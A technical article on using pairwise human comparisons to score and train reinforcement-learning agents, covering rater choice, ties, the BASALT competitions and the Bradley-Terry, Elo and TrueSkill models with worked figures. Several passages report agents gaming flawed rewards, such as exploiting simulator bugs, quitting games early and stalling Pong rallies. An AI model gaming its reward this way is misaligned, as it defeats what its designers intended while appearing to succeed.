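# Reliability of pairwise human comparisons as reward signals for agent behaviour

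## What pairwise comparisons of agent behaviour are for

In a pairwise comparison, a person judges which of two recorded agent behaviours is better. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. When nobody can write a satisfactory rule for those rewards, researchers collect pairwise comparisons. They use a statistical model to turn the judgements into scores, then use the scores to rank agents or train them.

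For example, a simulated robot with two legs might have to learn to walk. A rater watches two clips, each about a second and a half long, and judges in which one the robot walks better. In the left clip the robot shuffles forward in a crouch, while in the right clip it takes one long stride and begins to tip.

An *agent* is any system that takes a series of actions in an environment, in this case the program that drives the robot's joints. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose the next action, such as how hard to turn the knee given the position of the limbs. A *trajectory* is the full record of states and actions in one run. A *segment* is part of a trajectory, which the rater usually sees as a short clip. A *reward function* assigns a number to each step of behaviour, such as the distance the robot has just moved, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total. The sum of these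 numbers over a segment is its *partial return*. If nobody has written the reward function, a program can estimate it from raters' choices. This estimate is called a *reward model*.

### Alternatives to asking for a comparison

A designer could reward a walking robot for distance covered, which is easy to measure, but a robot that throws itself forward and falls would also earn that reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects similar failures, in which agents exploited flaws in a simulator to gain reward or left a game early to avoid negative rewards.

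Another method is to demonstrate the behaviour and infer the reward function from the demonstration. This requires someone who can produce the behaviour, and few people could steer a robot with many joints and a non-human body well enough to make it walk properly. Kaufmann and colleagues add that the true reward generally cannot be identified from demonstrations, that the agent struggles to outperform its demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate what they would want a machine to do.

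*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) formalises part of this argument for rewards that are weighted sums of features of behaviour. A demonstration implies that one trajectory is at least as good as the others from the same starting state, while a comparison can rank any two trajectories, wherever they began. Fewer weightings therefore fit the comparisons than fit the demonstrations, which leaves less uncertainty about the reward. The result assumes exact answers across the whole space of trajectories, which no rater will supply.

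Numerical rating is the closer alternative to comparison. A rater watches one clip and scores it, say from 1 to 10, but has to apply the same scale to every clip, which is difficult. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, chose comparisons mainly because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

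Evidence from outside robotics mostly agrees, although none of it comes from people judging agent behaviour. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reports seven experiments, each with 100 paid online workers randomly assigned either to give numbers or to compare. Comparing was faster in all seven tasks and less error-prone in all but one, judging advertising slogans, where giving numbers was slightly more accurate. Comparing reduced errors from 17% to 6% when workers judged the areas of circles, but only from 42% to 40% when they counted spelling mistakes. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged paintings both ways, and they agreed more when comparing in at least 14 of the 15 combinations of painting category and aesthetic quality.

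*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) provides more direct evidence, using scores that 50 people gave moment by moment while watching agents play three visual games. Similar behaviour often received very different scores. Ji and Chen attribute this to shifting standards, with viewers rewarding exploration early on and later expecting the agent to reach the goal, although inattention would produce much the same pattern. They converted the scores into comparisons within five-second windows, and when the original feedback was good, the resulting reward model trained better agents than one fitted to the raw scores. Nobody in the study chose between two clips, so it is stronger evidence for treating scores as relative than for asking people to make comparisons.

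There is also a serious case for ratings. White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a choice between two clips conveys a single bit of information, which doesn't include how much better the winner is or whether either clip is any good. If the robot falls over in both clips, the rater can prefer one fall to the other but can't mark both as failures.

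White and colleagues also tested the two formats on 20 non-experts, who spent half an hour on each. People gave 14.03 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, and found comparing more demanding. The agents trained on ratings did as well or better. Richer answers can't explain this result, because raters chose between only two marks, so a rating carried no more than one bit, just like a comparison. Comparing was faster than rating in the online tasks, and it was probably slower here because the material was clips, and each comparison required watching two of them. At 8.7 comparisons a minute, people got through more clips than when they rated.

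Later evidence for ratings relies largely on simulated raters. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), a rating-based method matched or beat three comparison-based methods on six simulated robot tasks, using the same number of labels. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) simulated six kinds of feedback and found that others matched or surpassed comparisons across its environments. In both studies a program computed the answers from the true reward. Metz and colleagues added random noise in some runs, but such simulations leave out drifting standards, which are the main argument against ratings. Kharyal and colleagues also recruited eight people, who used between 4 and 12 rating classes, but that experiment only compared one rating method with another. They cite a review of work from 2012 to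 2024 in which fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested with people other than their authors.

The choice of format remains open, and there are options besides pairwise choices and numerical scores. Some researchers ask raters how strongly they prefer a clip. Others show raters more than two clips at once. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that expert users who compared groups of behaviours for 21 minutes produced policies with an average reward of 1043, compared with 648 for pairwise comparisons. Comparisons look most useful where raters can tell better from worse but have no stable idea of what a score of 7 means. They are a poor choice if the designer needs to know whether the best agent is good enough.

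### The training loop of 2017

Earlier researchers had trained agents on human preferences, but in small or simple settings. Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up to the neural networks of the time. They used eight simulated robotics tasks, including a walker like the one above, and seven Atari games. Each has a written reward function, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to grade the result. Their training loop has five steps.

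1. The agent acts. Its policy, random at first, produces trajectories.
2. The program selects pairs of segments. It keeps three reward models, draws ten times as many candidate pairs as the raters will see, and passes on those where the three models disagree most about the likely choice. Segments last 1.5 seconds in the robotics tasks and 1.7 seconds in the games.
3. A rater picks the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". For the walker, the instructions gave first priority to moving the robot's centre to the right and used its height to break near-ties. A tie counts half for each clip, and the program discards a "can't tell".
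4. The program fits the reward models to all the choices so far, so that the preferred segments tend to get higher partial returns. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of a choice depends on the difference between two scores. It also allows for a 10% chance that the rater answered at random, since people slip even when the difference is plain.
5. The agent trains on the averaged output of the reward models, using an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, as if that output were the true reward. The changed policy produces new trajectories, and these supply new pairs.

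The steps run in parallel, so the agent never waits for a rater. Raters label most often at the start of training and less often as it continues. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons show an untrained policy.

With 700 human choices per robotics task, the agents came close to those trained on the true reward. On one task, a four-legged robot called Ant, human choices clearly worked better than simulated ones, apparently because raters were instructed to prefer a robot that stood upright, which turned out to help. The Atari games took 5,500 choices each and the results were patchier, though agents improved substantially on most games. In the driving game Enduro, raters rewarded any progress towards passing another car, and the agent outperformed one trained on the game's own score. In Qbert, the agent never learned to clear the first level, perhaps because short clips of that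 game are confusing.

Raters typically took three to five seconds to compare a pair, so each task required between half an hour and five hours of human time. The researchers estimated that 5,000 Atari labels cost about $36 in labour at 2017 prices, compared with $25 for computing.

The demonstration that best fits the method's purpose used no written reward. After 900 choices, made in less than an hour, a one-legged robot could do repeated backflips and land upright. However, the researchers made those choices themselves, and one of them also supplied the labels for two of the eight robotics tasks. Each result with human raters came from a single training run. The experiments were strong evidence that the loop could work, but much weaker evidence of how dependable raters are.

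### Ranking agents and rewarding them

The other use of comparisons is to evaluate finished policies, which is less demanding than the loop above. If two teams have each finished a walking policy and want to know whose is better, raters can compare clips of the two, and their choices determine a score for each policy. The score describes policies the raters have watched. It needs no reward model, and the policies don't change as a result.

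Training needs a reward for every step the agent takes, but raters see almost none of those steps. In the Atari experiments, 5,500 pairs of 25-step segments cover at most 275,000 steps, while the agent trained for 50 million. For more than 99% of steps, the reward model therefore has to extrapolate to behaviour that nobody has compared. Training also steers the policy towards whatever behaviour the model scores highly, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake.

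Christiano and colleagues saw this when they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The reward model had captured only part of the aim, which may be enough to rank the clips it learned from but was not enough to train an agent. The 2017 loop addresses this by collecting fresh comparisons of the agent's current behaviour.

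A reward model's accuracy on recorded behaviour is weak evidence that it is fit to train an agent on. Metz and colleagues found only a weak relation between how closely their learned rewards tracked the true reward on held-out data and how well the trained agents performed. On one simulated robot the agent fell short despite a close match, while on another it came near expert level though the match was poorer.

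### Agreement is not correctness

Both uses depend on the reliability and validity of the choices. *Reliability* is the degree to which repeating the comparisons, with the same or different raters, gives the same result. *Validity* is the degree to which the choices measure what the designer wants to measure.

Raters can agree reliably on the wrong choice, as the walking robot shows. The standard simulated tasks penalise large torques, the turning forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because a person watching a video cannot see torque. Suppose a designer plans to build the robot, and large torques would burn out its motors. One clip shows a fast gait with large torques, and the other shows a slightly slower gait with small ones. If ten raters all choose the fast gait, and all choose it again a week later, their judgments are perfectly reliable but wrong, because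 that gait would burn out the motors. A camera angle that misled every rater in the same way would cause a similar problem.

Adding raters helps with independent errors, which tend to cancel as choices accumulate. It does not remove errors that raters share, and the more raters agree on such an error, the more it looks like a fact.

Published error rates can mix validity with reliability. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, five of the seven tasks had known right answers, so "error" meant a wrong answer, which bears on validity. The other two tasks, on slogans and search relevance, had no known right answers, so "error" meant that workers disagreed with one another, which bears only on reliability.

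Disagreement between people's ratings and a written reward is just as ambiguous. The eight people in the study by Kharyal and colleagues often gave different ratings to trajectories that the task's reward function scored about the same. Kharyal and colleagues take this as a sign that people have preferences the written reward misses, but it could equally be noise. Having the same people rate the same trajectories again would help to tell these explanations apart, since real preferences should produce similar ratings the second time.

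A rater's ability to judge behaviour correctly depends on what they know. A *non-expert rater* knows little about the task beyond the instructions. Most of the 2017 raters were non-expert contractors who read a description of one or two sentences and, for the Atari games, also had to play for five minutes first. A *semi-expert rater* knows the task from experience or a short course but could not perform or verify all of it as a specialist could. Someone who has operated legged robots for a few weeks would be a semi-expert on the walking clips. They would probably spot a gait that is about to fail but could not work out the load on a motor. The label depends on the task as well as the person, so the same operator may be a non-expert on Pong.

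White and colleagues found that agents trained by an expert outperformed those trained by non-experts, but the expert was one of the authors and knew the learning method as well as the task. Each expert result also came from a single run. Results could vary widely among non-experts too. One of the seven people who rated clips of a running robot trained an agent whose final reward was below −10, while the other agents in the study usually finished above 20. White and colleagues suspect that this participant had not understood the task.

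## Choosing the raters, the clips and the question

Raters' knowledge, the clips they watch and the answers they may give all limit what a researcher can learn from their choices. The researcher settles all three before the first comparison, and a statistical model can't repair a bad decision afterwards.

The MineRL BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 are an unusually well documented example. Teams built agents for four tasks in the video game Minecraft: finding a cave, making a waterfall and taking a picture of it, penning two farm animals in a village, and building a house in the village's style. None of the tasks had a reward function. The organisers recorded the agents, showed people two videos at a time and asked which player had done better. They scored the agents with TrueSkill, a Bayesian rating system that keeps a mean and an uncertainty for each. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL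 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the first competition, and *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes the second. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes the public dataset of the second year's answers and the form that raters filled in.

### Whom to recruit and how to screen them

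In 2021 a small pool of hired contractors, eight of whom Shah and colleagues thank by name, made the thousands of comparisons behind the final ranking. A group this small is easy to instruct, but any habit its members share affects every score. In 2022 the organisers turned to Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Workers needed an approval rate of at least 99% and 10,000 completed jobs. They also had to get at least 65% of the tick-boxes right in a Minecraft quiz, with questions such as what a bed is for and which creatures can hurt the player. The instructions also required five hours' experience of the game, which the organisers had no obvious way to check.

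The organisers removed 417 poor answers, or 12% of the total, which left 3,049 valid answers from 65 workers. The most active worker supplied about a tenth of the answers. These workers were semi-experts in a fairly weak sense. The approval rate reflects how satisfied earlier customers were, and the quiz tested some knowledge of the game, but neither measures whether someone can judge a house.

Pairs with an obvious answer come closer to such a test. In *Event-Driven Video Generation* (2026), 120 crowd workers compared computer-generated videos, and a tenth of the assignments were attention checks of this kind. The researchers also repeated some pairs with the sides swapped. They dropped anyone who failed more than 20% of the checks or gave conflicting answers on two or more repeats. The obvious pairs catch people who click at random. The repeats are a riskier filter, because an honest rater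 may change their mind about a close pair, and dropping such raters makes the rest look more reliable than raters in general.

Researchers can instead pay for specialists or do the judging themselves. *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues) cites a study of language tasks in which researchers and paid workers agreed on only 38% of items in one task and 46% in another. But the researchers agreed with one another on only 60% of a small subset, so much of the disagreement may come from questions without a clear answer.

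Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) argue in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, their plan for the 2021 event, that biased raters are not a major problem in the competition because teams should aim for whatever the raters will favour. They add that in real applications the judgements would have to track real-world value. Their argument is fair for awarding prizes, but anyone who wants to use the judgements as a reward signal still has to show that they are valid.

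The 2021 organisers also ran a public leaderboard where competitors and other volunteers could compare agents. Its ranking was completely different from the final one. Shah and colleagues plausibly attribute this to a shortage of comparisons, but the two rankings also came from different judges.

### What each video shows

BASALT raters judged whole runs. Two seconds of an agent placing planks would not show whether it finishes a house or whether the house suits the village. An answer took about five minutes on average, and the organisers spent $14,849, or almost $5 per valid answer, compared with less than a cent per label for Atari in 2017. A whole run also gives a learning program little information, because a house-building run can last 14,400 steps and the rater's choice doesn't indicate which of them mattered. Whole runs are therefore better for ranking agents than for training them.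 Segments suit training as long as good and bad behaviour look different within a few seconds.

Raters may not watch the whole of a run they are given. House-building runs could last 12 minutes, yet raters spent an average of 6.3 minutes on each pair. Some runs probably ended early, and raters could play both videos at once, but some skipping seems likely. Later studies guard against this. In *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge* (2026), crowd workers compared teaching videos made by AI agents. The software blocked skipping ahead and accepted an answer only after both videos had played in full, though raters could still look away.

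Both videos in a BASALT pair used the same Minecraft seed, the number that generates the world, so both agents started in the same place. This prevents an agent from winning a comparison just because it started beside a cave while the other started on an open plain. A ranking from ten or so worlds may still favour agents that happen to suit those worlds. There is more reason to mix starting points when the comparisons are used for training, because the reward model has to score a situation however the agent got there. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that mixing becomes awkward when the two clips show agents pursuing different goals.

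Pairs can also be too easy to compare. NotYourRL, the team that came third in 2021, trained a reward model on clips without asking any human to compare them. The team always ranked human demonstrations above agents' clips, agents' clips above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The model predicted the higher-ranked clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks, but it did not visibly improve the agent, and the team left it out of the final entry. Shah and colleagues suggest that the good and bad clips were easy to tell apart but revealed too little about the task.

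### Hidden names and random sides

Raters who know which team built an agent may judge the team's reputation. BASALT raters knew the players only as "left player" and "right player". In *Timeline-Bench* (2026), 43 professional video editors compared films cut by AI agents with reference edits. The two versions were labelled "Version A" and "Version B" and shown in random order.

The order of the options matters even when names are hidden. Kaufmann and colleagues list habits known from survey research, such as favouring the first or last option, or giving the same answer every time to finish the task. They found no study that measures these habits in reward learning.

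Suppose that a fifth of all answers are "left" whatever the videos show, and that two agents are equally good. If agent A is always on the left, it wins 60% of the comparisons. Randomising the sides brings this down to the correct 50%, but the careless answers still make every difference between agents look smaller than it is. An agent that attentive raters prefer 70% of the time would win only 66%, and collecting more of the same answers doesn't correct that.

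### Ties and "can't tell"

Some researchers make raters choose one of the two clips, as in *Event-Driven Video Generation*. Raters then can't use "tie" to avoid a hard decision. But those who see no difference have to guess, and their guesses look just like a genuine split of opinion.

BASALT raters could answer "draw", and in 2022 they often did.

| Task | Time limit per run | Valid answers | Draws | Draw rate |
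|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | 3 minutes | 722 | 201 | 28% |
| Make a waterfall | 5 minutes | 682 | 210 | 31% |
| Build an animal pen | 5 minutes | 914 | 404 | 44% |
| Build a house | 12 minutes | 731 | 320 | 44% |

A draw is evidence that two agents are close, and TrueSkill can use it as such, so Milani and colleagues go too far in calling the draws uninformative. They collected extra answers on the last two tasks to make up for them. The main problem is that a draw can mean two good houses, two failures to build anything, or a rater who couldn't decide. Shared failure probably explains many of the draws on the two harder tasks. An automatic analysis of the raters' written reasons in *BEDD* classed 32% of those for the animal pen and 28% of those for the house as negative, compared with 17% for the waterfall.

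A separate "can't tell" option removes some of the ambiguity. In *Video2World* (2026), coding agents rebuilt filmed scenes as interactive simulations, and three raters judged each of 83 pairs. For two pairs, all three raters chose "unable to judge", and both simulations in each of those pairs had failed to build. Recording those answers as ties would have suggested that the simulations worked and were similar in quality. Raters don't necessarily overuse the option. The editors in *Timeline-Bench* chose it in only 7 of 2,589 judgements, though they had to give a reason each time.

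A researcher also has to decide how to score ties. The main score in *Timeline-Bench* is the share of judgements in which the agent's film wins or ties. An agent that tied every time would score 100% under that rule, but 50% if a tie counted as half a win.

Milani and colleagues put the draw rate for 2021 at 80%, more than twice the overall rate for 2022. They take the fall as support for the new evaluation method, but grant that the change of workforce may explain it. The agents had also changed, since teams in 2022 could build on a model already trained on Minecraft videos, and all the solutions could navigate. In 2021 every entry had scored about the same at building houses, so a draw may often have been the right answer. The 2022 comparisons also included two human players and an agent that acted at random, which made some comparisons easy to judge. The organisers had also begun to require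 written reasons and discard poor answers.

Any of these changes could have lowered the draw rate. Showing the 2021 videos to the 2022 raters would separate the effect of the raters from that of the agents. Even then, fewer draws would not prove better judgement, since raters who guess when they see no difference also produce fewer draws.

### Asking for a written reason

In 2022 every BASALT answer needed a justification of at least 100 characters. The organisers read these and removed answers with copied or irrelevant text. Milani and colleagues say this helped substantially and recommend it for future competitions, though they did not compare results with and without it. The minimum length matters because a rater can meet a very low one without giving a reason. The Teaching Monster challenge required only eight characters, so "the left" would have been long enough.

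Raters' reasons also show what standard they applied. One BASALT rater justified a choice on the cave task by saying that the winner had explored more new places while the other player stood idle, without mentioning a cave. That may be a sensible way to separate two failures, but it means that some of the score rewards wandering, which matters to a designer who wants the agent to find caves.

Asking raters for a written reason catches inattention better than error, since a careful rater can convincingly defend a wrong choice. It is probably also a weaker filter now than when the BASALT workers wrote their reasons, between November 2022 and January 2023, because a worker can ask a chatbot for a plausible 100-character reason.

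### What the 2022 scores establish

The final scores average each agent's results over the four tasks, on a scale where zero is the average entry and one unit is roughly the spread among entries. The two human players scored 2.43 and 2.17. The winning team, GoUp, scored 0.73, the runner-up 0.13 and the random agent −1.35. The organisers' baseline, which imitated recordings of human players, scored −0.32. Eight of the 11 teams in the table scored around that baseline, between −0.15 and −0.38.

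On every task, both humans beat every agent and the random agent came last, so the top and bottom of the ranking are secure. Milani and colleagues recommend including a random agent as a check on the raters, because a good score for it would suggest that their answers made no sense. They make an exception for questions about damage to the village, since an agent that achieves nothing may also do no damage. The two humans were researchers on the study and expert players, so the gap doesn't show how far the agents were from an ordinary player.

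The order in the middle of the table means much less. In 2021 the top three teams scored 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, and Shah and colleagues thought that a second evaluation might well reorder them. Several adjacent entries in the 2022 table have even closer scores. The scores are close partly because the scale divides by the spread among entries. The humans and the random agent account for most of that spread, so the differences between teams look small.

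Scores from different years can't be compared. The team KAIROS won in 2021 with 0.67 and scored −0.36 in 2022, but it had built a new agent and faced a different field, so the drop doesn't show that its work got worse. The organisers could have linked the two scales by entering some of the 2021 agents again.

A high score also doesn't mean that an agent completed the task, because an overall preference combines how well it did on different parts of the task. To check completion, the BASALT form included more specific questions, such as whether each player had made a waterfall. GoUp's agent made waterfalls at a rate closer to the humans', but did much worse at choosing a location and taking the picture.

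### Comparing two long videos

To compare two videos, a rater has to remember one while judging the other, or divide their attention between them. Both get harder as the videos get longer.

*Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposes SeqRank, a method that reuses trajectories the rater has already seen. Ordinarily, 100 comparisons involve 200 trajectories. SeqRank compares each new trajectory with an earlier one, so 100 comparisons involve only 101. In the more successful version, root comparison, the earlier trajectory is always the best so far, so the rater keeps one favourite in mind and judges whether the new trajectory is better.

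SeqRank also infers some answers from earlier ones. If B beat A, and C then beats B, the program records that C beats A. For *M* trajectories in random order, root comparison produces on average 2(*M* − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*M*)) ordered pairs. With 101 trajectories, 100 answers give about 192 pairs.

In simulated tasks, root comparison improved average reward by 29% for walking and running robots, and average success rate by 25% for robot arms. But the raters were also simulated and never contradicted themselves, so these results don't test whether inferring the missing answers is safe with people. The researchers also recruited 35 people. Five of them trained agents from scratch with 200 answers, and in their trials root comparison beat ordinary pairs by 47.7%. Participants rated their satisfaction at 3.93 out of 5 for root comparison and 2.20 for ordinary pairs, and said comparing against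 their favourite was convenient.

The inferences assume that preferences are transitive and that one of any two segments is always better. SeqRank does not allow for draws, but BASALT raters called 37% of their pairs a draw. A rater's mistake can also spread to the inferred pairs. If a rater wrongly prefers a new segment to the current favourite, the program infers that the new segment is better than every segment the favourite had beaten. The inferred pairs are not independent evidence, and counting them as if they were would overstate how much feedback people gave.

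Another approach is to help raters see what matters. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024) first had 12 people compare videos of a robot arm moving cans from one table to another. One participant failed to notice a can bumping the table. Another put great weight on not knocking cans over, until they saw a robot pick up a fallen can without difficulty. Several found the work tedious.

The researchers then built an interface with buttons that jump to key moments, such as a collision or the instant of release, and charts that show when some feature of a run is unusual. The interface starts with pairs of very different runs, so that raters can settle on their criteria, and then moves on to pairs of similar ones. It occasionally repeats a pair and displays praise if the rater gives the same answer, or a suggestion to take a break if not.

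In a test with 42 people, half used this interface and half used a plain one. Each person judged 105 pairs and saw ten of them again during the session. Users of the new interface gave the same answer to repeated pairs 89% of the time, compared with 79% for users of the plain one. They took 39% longer, about 31 minutes instead of 22, but did not report a significantly higher mental load.

Reliability improved, but the cause is uncertain because the highlights, the order of the pairs and the messages all changed together. Highlights might even reduce validity. If a chart draws attention to path length, raters may consistently choose the shorter path whether or not length matters. The two groups were about equally likely to feel that they had missed important details. The clips lasted only a few seconds, so the study shows that people overlook things even in short videos, but not how well highlights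 would work in a 12-minute one.

### When a run lasts for hours

Raters can't watch two runs of several hours for every comparison, so they have to judge excerpts or the final product. *PlaylistEval* (2026) used excerpts, although its raters compared written answers to questions about very long videos, some lasting a day or more, rather than an agent's behaviour. A language model picked out the moments relevant to each question and answer, and the interface underlined the differences between the two answers. The typical worker needed 7 to 11 minutes.

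In this arrangement, the raters' judgement depends on what the model selects. If the model leaves out the decisive moment, every rater misses it, and this is another shared error that extra raters can't remove. A researcher could estimate how often the selection changes the result by having some people watch the full recordings for a sample of pairs and comparing their choices with those of the other raters.

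The editors in *Timeline-Bench* saw the finished films and a line about the audience and purpose, but not the full brief or how the agent had worked. This is a reasonable way to judge a film, since its audience sees only the result, but the editors' judgments don't show whether the agent followed its instructions.

For other tasks, the designer also cares about how the agent reached the result. BASALT agents had to build a house without harming the village, and raters who watched the full videos reported whether each player had taken animals, damaged buildings or attacked villagers. A picture of the finished house would leave most of that out, so an agent that had attacked a villager could still win the comparison by building a better-looking house.

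## Turning choices into scores

When the raters have finished, the researcher has a list of which agent won each comparison. To turn the list into scores, the researcher has to assume something about why raters sometimes prefer A to B and sometimes B to A, and the usual assumption is almost a century old.

### A true position plus noise

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone set out to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or children's drawings. He supposed that each item has a true position on a scale, and that each viewing gives a noisy impression, somewhat above or below that position. A rater who compares two items picks the one that makes the higher impression. The closer two items are on the scale, the more often noise reverses their order. The share of raters' choices that favour item A over item B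 therefore indicates how far A is above B, in units of noise.

Let *a* and *b* be the true positions of two agents, and let *β* be the standard deviation of the noise. If the noise is Gaussian (the familiar bell curve), equally large for both agents and independent between them, then

P(A beats B) = Φ((*a* − *b*) / (*β*√2))

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. If raters choose A 75% of the time, A is about 0.95*β* above B.

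This is the simplest of the five cases Thurstone distinguished, and he thought it fit only for "rather coarse scaling". His full law replaces *β*√2 with √(*g*² + *h*² − 2*rgh*), where *g* and *h* are the noise of the two items and *r* is the correlation between their errors. Even if *r* is the same for every pair, *n* items have 2*n* − 1 unknowns, so a researcher needs at least five items to solve for them. Most later work avoids this by assuming equal noise, as in the simplest case.

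The Bradley-Terry model comes from the same story with noise of a different shape. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect many derivations of it, and one uses Gumbel noise, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail towards high values. Write *p* = exp(*a*) and *q* = exp(*b*) for the *strengths* of the two agents. With Gumbel noise of standard size, the chance that B's impression falls below *x* is exp(−*q* exp(−*x*)). Multiplying this by the probability density of A's impression at *x*, and integrating over all *x*, gives

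P(A beats B) = *p* / (*p* + *q*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*)))

Hamilton and colleagues also report a psychological reason for each noise distribution. If an impression averages many small stimuli, its noise tends towards a Gaussian, but if it depends on the strongest stimulus, the noise usually tends towards a Gumbel. Thurstone's model would therefore fit a rater who averages over a whole clip, and Bradley-Terry would fit one who remembers the most impressive moment.

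The choice between the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models hardly matters in practice. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time. Bradley-Terry then predicts that A beats C 90% of the time, and Thurstone's model predicts 91.1%. Telling these predictions apart would take thousands of comparisons. The models diverge more for very unequal agents, but there raters' occasional mistakes probably matter more than the assumed shape of the noise.

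### Three agents worked by hand

Suppose raters compare three walking policies, 20 times per pair. A beats B 15–5, B beats C 15–5, and A beats C 18–2. The *likelihood* of a set of scores is the probability that the model would then assign to exactly these results. Its logarithm is easier to handle, because it adds up over the choices:

ln L = 15 ln P(A beats B) + 5 ln P(B beats A) + 15 ln P(B beats C) + 5 ln P(C beats B) + 18 ln P(A beats C) + 2 ln P(C beats A)

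The best-fitting scores maximize this sum. In the Bradley-Terry model, this happens when each agent's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A has 33 wins, B has 20 and C has 7.

Strengths of 9, 3 and 1 satisfy the condition. A's expected wins are 20 × 9/12 = 15 against B and 20 × 9/10 = 18 against C, which add up to 33. The totals for B and C also match. In this example the model reproduces each pair's result too, because the results fit the Bradley-Terry rule that odds multiply along a chain. A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, so A should beat C at 9 to 1, which matches the 18–2 result.

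With more agents nobody can guess the strengths, but a short calculation finds them. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, describes a method that goes back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's work in the 1920s. Start with any positive strengths, and replace each agent's strength with

total wins ÷ the sum, over its opponents, of (comparisons with that opponent) / (own strength + opponent's strength)

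Starting from 1, 1 and 1, the first round gives 33/20 = 1.65, 20/20 = 1 and 7/20 = 0.35. The second gives about 1.88, 0.89 and 0.28, and further rounds bring the ratios to 9 : 3 : 1. Every round raises the likelihood until it reaches its maximum. Other methods exist, including some based on random walks between the agents, which *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) describes as coming close to the maximum-likelihood answer.

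Only the ratios mean anything, since multiplying every strength by ten leaves each prediction unchanged. Chess players express such ratios on the Elo scale, where 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1:

difference in points = 400 × log₁₀(odds)

Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a gap of 191 points, and odds of 9 to 1 to a gap of 382. If B has a score of 1500, A has 1691 and C has 1309.

These figures are less precise than they look. If the 60 choices are independent, the 191-point gap between A and B has a standard error of about 78 points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 38 to 344 points. A is very probably better than B, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

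The scores can also hide a poor fit, because for a given number of comparisons per pair they depend only on each agent's total wins. Suppose A had beaten B 20–0, B had beaten C 20–0, and A had beaten C only 13–7. The totals would again be 33, 20 and 7, so the fitted scores would be the same, but the model would now predict each pair's results badly. Anyone who publishes scores should therefore also publish the results for each pair.

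### Updating after every comparison

Arpad Elo developed his rating system for chess in 1959, when refitting every player's score after each game would have been impractical. His system updates only the ratings of the two players in a game. The winner gains *K* × (1 − expected result) and the loser loses the same amount, where the expected result is the winner's predicted chance of winning and *K* sets the step size. With *K* = 24, a win earns 12 points against an equally rated opponent, 18 against one rated 191 points higher, and 6 against one rated 191 points lower. Elo's original version assumed Gaussian noise, as in Thurstone's model, but most current versions use the Bradley-Terry formula.

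An Elo rating doesn't show whether it rests on three games or three hundred. *TrueSkill* (Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, 2006) describes a system that does, which Microsoft built to match players in online games. The system gives each agent a mean *μ*, the best guess of its skill, and a value *σ* for the uncertainty in that guess. It also assumes that every performance includes Thurstone's noise *β*, and that two performances result in a draw if they differ by less than a *draw margin* *ε*.

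By default, a new agent has *μ* = 25 and *σ* = 25/3 (about 8.33), and *β* is half of *σ* (about 4.17). Before each comparison, the system adds a very small amount to *σ*² in case skill has changed. The draw margin, *ε*, depends on how often draws are expected. The code for one version of TrueSkill on Docs.rs assumes 10%, which gives *ε* = 0.74. If one new agent beats another, the update goes as follows.

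1. Combine the sources of spread: *c* = √(2*β*² + *σ*² + *σ*²) = √(34.7 + 69.5 + 69.5) = 13.18.
2. Express the winner's expected lead, less the draw margin, in units of *c*: *t* = (25 − 25 − 0.74) / 13.18 = −0.056.
3. Find how surprising the win was. This is *v*, the height of the bell curve at *t* divided by the area below *t*: 0.398 / 0.478 = 0.834. An expected win gives a value near zero, and an upset gives a large one.
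4. Move the means apart. Each shifts by *v* × *σ*²/*c* = 0.834 × 69.5 / 13.18 = 4.40, so the winner rises to 29.40 and the loser falls to 20.60.
5. Reduce the uncertainty. Each *σ*² shrinks by the fraction *v*(*v* + *t*) × *σ*²/*c*² = 0.26, so *σ* falls from 8.33 to 7.17.

The documentation for a Python version of TrueSkill gives the same result, with means of 29.396 and 20.604 and an uncertainty of 7.171 for each. These figures depend on the expected rate of draws. If draws were impossible, the means would be about 29.2 and 20.8. If 44% of comparisons were expected to end in draws, the rate seen in two of the BASALT tasks, the means would be about 30.1 and 19.9, because a decisive result would then imply a larger gap in skill.

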